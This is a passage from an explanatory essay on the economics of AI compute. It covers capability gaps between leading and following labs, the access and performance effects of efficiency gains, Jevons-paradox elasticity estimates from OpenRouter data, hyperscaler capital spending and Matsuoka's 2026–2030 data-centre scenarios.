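*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which Gundlach wrote with four colleagues, shows that the convergence result depends on how one measures ability. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, the gap after t years is

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀)

If P has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both labs approach the same limit. If P has no ceiling, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log(log C). If P grows in proportion to log C, as Epoch AI's index roughly does, the gap is proportional to t·log(b/a), so a follower with a fixed budget falls further behind by the same amount every year.

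Two models can differ by less than one percentage point in their accuracy on single steps and by a factor of ten in the length of task they can complete. If a model gets each step right with 99% probability, its chance of finishing a task without a mistake drops to one half at about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it drops to one half at about 690 steps.

The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It assumes that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and that a follower keeps spending what GPT-4 cost. Its formulas give these values:

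| Years since GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. After ten years the follower has nearly caught up on one-hour tasks, while the leader can do tasks more than 200 times as long. Which column matters depends on the use. Someone who wants an hour of routine programming done would hardly notice the difference, but only the leader's model could take on a year-long project.

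A cheap phone can already beat any human at chess, so more compute makes no difference to a person's chance of winning. A stronger engine still has an advantage against other engines, though. Stronger AI systems would likewise have an advantage in markets or cyberattacks, where success depends on outperforming an opponent. The paper's framework does not cover winner-take-all contests, in which even a tiny lead could be decisive.

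For governments, this difference determines what export controls can achieve. If an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a hazardous laboratory procedure, chip controls can delay a country but not stop it for good, as long as its algorithms and hardware keep improving. If the danger keeps growing with ability, the controls can maintain a lead.

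### AI systems that do AI research

Both papers assume that better algorithms reach everyone at the same rate, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that secret algorithms would slow the followers. A lab with more compute might also discover more algorithms, because it can run more AI systems on its own research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from using AI this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

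If a leader's private algorithms improved fourfold a year while its followers' improved at the ordinary rate of 2.8-fold, a tenfold gap in effective compute would double in two years, even if the leader bought no extra chips. This would require AI agents that are good at finding new methods, and the evidence so far is that they are better at engineering than at judging ideas. Researchers could also limit the gap by carrying the methods to other labs, as they have done before.

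Leaders could protect their lead by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Followers could not learn from those models' outputs, and published measurements would understate how far behind they are, because they cover only models that outsiders can test.

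## Whether efficiency gains reduce the return on large compute investments

People who say that cheaper methods undermine large compute investments usually mean one of three things: that the world will spend less on compute, that the chips and models companies have already paid for will earn less than expected, or that the largest investor will lose its lead. Any one can be true while the others are false, so a leader can stay ahead of its followers and still lose money on its chips. In the late 1990s, for example, telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Internet traffic kept growing quickly, but the price of carrying it collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, which owned some of the largest networks, went bankrupt in 2002.

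### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, named two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance.

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and a new technique makes every FLOP ten times as effective. The follower can now train the model that only the leader could train before, while the leader moves on to a better one. Because both labs gain equally, the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute.

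The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The leader loses its advantage only if something blocks the performance effect, and the main obstacle they propose is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value.

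Many paying customers seem to be near a ceiling of this kind. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on an index of test scores, but 90% of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. A leader can therefore keep a technical lead that only some customers will pay for.

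### Jevons's coal argument and the rebound effect

Whether total spending falls when something gets cheaper depends on how much more of it people use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote about coal, which Britain depended on. He thought more efficient engines would use it up faster, though some people hoped they would make it last longer. An engine that burns less coal makes steam power cheaper, so factories install more engines, and industries that could not afford steam begin to use it. He reported that in Scottish ironmaking, the coal needed for a ton of iron had fallen by more than two thirds, and total coal use had then risen tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

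Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Total use still falls if the extra use is smaller than the expected saving, but it rises if the extra use is larger, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox.

The elasticity of demand, ε, measures the response. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls tenfold and ε stays the same throughout, customers buy 10^ε times as much at a tenth of the price, so their spending changes by a factor of

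10^ε / 10 = 10^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity ε | Amount bought | Total spending | Share of the expected saving cancelled by the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 24% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 59% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 1.58 times | 165% |

If the price falls because each answer needs a tenth of the compute, and sellers pass on the whole saving, compute use changes by the same factor as spending. If sellers keep some of the saving, so that their costs fall tenfold but they cut prices only fivefold, customers with an elasticity of 1.2 buy 6.9 times as much, and compute use falls by 31%. The formula also leaves out training. A lab decides how much to spend on training by estimating what a better model would earn, which depends only partly on the price of existing models.

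### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from more than 32,000 daily records of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Comparing all the models gave 0.55, which is probably too low because better models both cost more and attract more use. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, and comparing those companies gave estimates of 1.08 and 1.11. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

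Even an elasticity of 1.11 overstates how much total AI use responds to price, because a customer who switches to a cheaper host of the same model adds nothing to total demand. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The researchers therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because firms may take years to decide how to use AI.

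Other studies of OpenRouter data also find elasticities of about one or less. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, estimates an elasticity of almost exactly one. *State of AI* (2026) found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of less than 0.1, but this comparison across models has the same problem with quality as the 0.55 estimate.

A large discount in the summer of 2026 provided a rough test of how use responds to price. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Luna, the cheapest; Terra, in the middle; and Sol, at the top. OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenAI cut its own prices on 30 July, bringing the total reductions to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed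 at full price, rose by about a tenth.

At those discounts, customers spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna, which implies elasticities of roughly 1.9 and 1.1. But about three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, so their use was probably growing anyway. In the six days after the discount ended, their use was 38% higher than during it, even though their price had doubled. The episode is good evidence that a lab can win customers from rivals by cutting its price, but weak evidence that lower prices raise spending on AI overall.

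### Token prices and the cost of a finished task

The formula describes customers who keep buying the same quality at a lower price, but many customers upgrade. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Demirer and colleagues also cite an estimate by the venture firm Menlo Ventures that companies' annual spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of that year. If the average price was flat across the market, the growth came more from better models and new uses than from cheaper tokens.

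Customers ultimately care about what a finished task costs. If a customer can retry a failed attempt and easily see whether it worked, the average cost is

tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ chance of success

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $1 per finished task, while one that costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs about 63 cents per finished task. A customer who must also pay someone to check each attempt has even more reason to choose the second model.

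The cost of a fixed task can fall very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, cost about $4,500 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% at about $0.50 per puzzle, roughly 9,000 times cheaper. This may be an unusually favourable case, because developers are trying to beat these puzzles.

Efficiency gains can lower the price per token, but customers also give AI systems longer tasks. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that requests from AI agents use about fifteen times as many tokens as requests from people. If the price per token falls tenfold and a customer moves from chat to agents, each request costs 1.5 times as much as before.

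Zhang and Zhang base a theoretical argument on this shift. In their model, cheaper inference leads software developers to build agents that reason for longer, keep more text in memory and call more tools. Demand for compute then rises by more than the price falls, which they call a structural Jevons paradox. Matsuoka doubts that the extra token use will last, because agents use most of those tokens to reread the same text, and companies that have seen their bills are learning to avoid this.

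### Matthew Barnett's case for higher spending

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued the 36 innovations) argued for Epoch AI that better algorithms would raise spending on compute, even as a share of the economy. He did not rely on the Jevons paradox, warning that most studies of modern energy markets find that increased use offsets only part of the savings from efficiency, so total energy use still falls. No economic law determines whether AI will resemble water, where greater efficiency has often increased consumption, or cars, where better fuel economy has mostly just lowered costs.

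He argued that the answer depends on how easily businesses can substitute AI for other things they pay for, above all human labour. If they can do so easily, cheaper AI will take a larger share of total spending, but if AI is mainly useful alongside those things, it will take a smaller share. He also pointed to the performance effect, in which a technique that still works at the largest scale makes a big run more worthwhile because the lab gets a better model for the same money. He thought DeepSeek's main techniques were of this kind, whereas distillation mostly helps followers.

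Barnett's own precedent is mixed. The price of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, according to the economist William Nordhaus. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash, and Barnett put it at about 0.6% in 2025, even though computing kept getting cheaper. He suggests that the market became saturated, since a person with one phone gains little from a second.

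He wrote that AI would follow the same course if it stopped improving at roughly the level of a chatbot. He expected it to do more, because AI that could replace workers would open a far larger market. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, so if AI could do everything they do, spending on compute might rise a hundredfold.

That last step also assumes that compute would remain scarce. If several companies could sell equally good AI workers and build chips freely, competition would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running it, and total spending would again depend on the elasticity. The rest of the argument is conditional, as Barnett says. Efficiency gains should raise spending if AI will take over new kinds of work, and lower it if AI is nearly a finished product.

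### What happened after January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Many investors apparently thought that AI labs would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. Nvidia's shares had recovered by that summer, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

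The largest cloud companies did not cut back. The Financial Times has added up the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta:

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $246 billion | +63% |
| 2025 | $410 billion | +67% |
| 2026 (planned) | $725 billion | +77% |

Tom's Hardware reported the 2026 figure after the companies' first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans again in July. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

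So far, the prediction that spending would fall has been wrong, but that does not prove that efficiency caused the rise. Suppose new uses would have increased demand for AI fivefold at unchanged prices, while the price fell tenfold and the price elasticity of demand was 0.5. Spending would rise by about 60% (5 × 0.32 ≈ 1.6), even though the price fall had cut it by about two thirds from what it would otherwise have been. Measuring the effect of efficiency would require knowing what companies would have spent without it.

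There are other explanations for the increase in spending. Each cloud company fears losing customers to the others if it builds too little. Part of the extra money in 2026 also buys the same equipment at higher prices. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in one quarter, and that memory makes up 40% to 50% of the component cost of an AI chip. Some demand also depends on money from suppliers. Analysts he cites count more than $800 billion of circular deals, in which companies such as Nvidia invest in their own customers.

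Barnett's evidence has a similar weakness. He pointed out that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. That refutes the idea that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it does not show that better algorithms caused the growth.

### Obsolete models and cheap competitors

A company's earlier investments can lose their value even while total spending rises, and models lose theirs fastest. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its tokens, and that none of the ten had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. A lab therefore has only a few months to earn back what it spent on training, though some of what it learned carries over to the next model.

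Chips stay useful longer than models because they can run later models, including a rival's open-weight model. An efficiency gain that makes a model obsolete may therefore leave the chips just as useful.

Open-weight models increase the loss by limiting what an ageing closed model can charge. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same test scores. The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose to 45% and fell back to 25% during 2025. Matsuoka reports that Chinese open-weight models alone passed 50% in early 2026. But expensive models still earned much of the revenue on OpenRouter. In late May, Anthropic received about 42% of that revenue with about 11% of the tokens.

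*OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by Asplund at the private research firm Sacra, estimates that as usage shifts to cheap models, OpenRouter's token volume has nearly tripled since March while its revenue per token has fallen by about 60%. This implies that revenue rose by about a fifth. Growth of 29% a month would nearly triple revenue in four months, so the estimates cannot all cover the same period.

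Prices of closed models began to fall in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Luna's price fell by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra's by 20%, while Sol's stayed the same. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cuts as passing on efficiency gains, but Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The reason affects the return on investment because a lab keeps its profit on each token when it passes on a cost saving, but gives some of it up when it cuts prices only to match a rival.

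The most expensive models have since become cheaper too. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same prices, also 20% below its predecessor's. Astra's price for input it has already processed fell by 60%.

Evidence on companies' AI spending is mixed. In June, *Tokenomics* (2026), a note by the trading firm Citadel Securities, pointed to a fall in an index that tracks the price and mix of the tokens companies buy, and suggested that companies were moving to cheaper models. The same firm's *Elastic Expectations* shows that AI spending per employee rose by nearly 50% in July among the 1% of firms where it was highest, though these may not be representative of other firms.

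### What the labs have to earn

AI companies need very large revenues to justify what investors have paid for them. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, worked backwards from the companies' valuations to the revenue they would need in ten years:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $852 billion (March 2026) | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| Annualized revenue at the time | About $24 billion | Over $47 billion |
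| Revenue needed if investors require 15% a year and 25% of revenue becomes free cash | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Revenue needed if investors require 10% a year and 40% of revenue becomes free cash | $347 billion | $386 billion |

In the more demanding case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. Peterson does not predict that the labs will miss these targets, and notes they could also earn money from drug royalties or stakes in other businesses. But the targets leave little room for a fall in revenue. If prices fell tenfold and the elasticity were 0.8, a lab selling only tokens would lose 37% of its revenue.

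An efficiency gain might not reduce an AI developer's total costs. Anthropic, for example, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to capacity that it must pay for even if the chips sit idle. An efficiency gain lets Anthropic serve more customers with that capacity, which is very valuable while it has more demand than it can meet. If demand fell short, the gain would leave more of the capacity idle.

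### Scenarios for the data centres

In a July 2026 report, Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, tried to work out when new data centres would fail to pay for themselves. The report presents scenarios rather than a forecast, and its probabilities are his own judgments. He wrote it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude and used OpenAI's ChatGPT to get comments on the drafts. Both companies are among those he analyses.

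He measures the cost of inference by how much data a chip reads from memory, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters to generate each token. By his estimate, the newest chips bought in 2026 cost about 17 cents per petabyte (a million gigabytes), including the purchase price, while older H100 chips that are already paid off cost about 5 cents. Owners of old chips can therefore profit at prices that would lose money for a newcomer. Companies that bought when hardware prices were at their peak run the greatest risk of never earning back their investment.

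The announced building plans would increase capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029. Matsuoka assumes that better methods reduce the data moved per token by 30% a year. If token use doubles every year, the data that chips must move grows 1.4-fold a year, or 2.7-fold in three years, which just fills the new capacity. If token use grows 1.5-fold a year, the data moved grows by only 16% in three years, and the chips run at about 45% of capacity. If efficiency improves by 45% a year, token use has to grow 2.4-fold a year to keep the data centres solvent, compared with 1.6-fold if efficiency improves by 15% a year.

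This calculation treats growth in token use as separate from efficiency, but the rebound effect links them. If prices also fell by 30% a year and nothing else increased demand, token use would double annually only if the price elasticity of demand were about 1.9. That is well above the estimates from comparing hosts of the same model, so new capabilities would have to account for the rest of the growth.

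Matsuoka describes five outcomes for 2026 to 2030:

| Scenario | His probability | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlords | 25% | Demand is barely sufficient, and owners of paid-off chips set the prices |
| Commoditization crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7-fold a year, or premium prices follow cheap ones down, and recently bought capacity loses much of its value |
| Jevons absorption | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5-fold a year, and all the new capacity pays for itself |
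| New value in software | 18% | Premium prices hold, and profits move to software that chooses and coordinates models |
| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls on models divide the world market |

Recent growth in token use has been well above Matsuoka's threshold. Google said it processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about seven times as many as a year earlier. Matsuoka discounts such figures because they include AI summaries that Google adds to search results without users requesting them, and because some companies sell tokens below cost. He puts the underlying growth at two to three times a year, which is at or slightly above the threshold, and expects it to slow as companies ration their AI budgets.

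One of his warning signs is a price cut of more than 30% on a flagship closed model, which he would take as a sign that premium prices were starting to fall as cheaper models' prices already had. The 20% price cuts to Astra and Fable are below that threshold. A second 20% cut would bring the total reduction to 36%.
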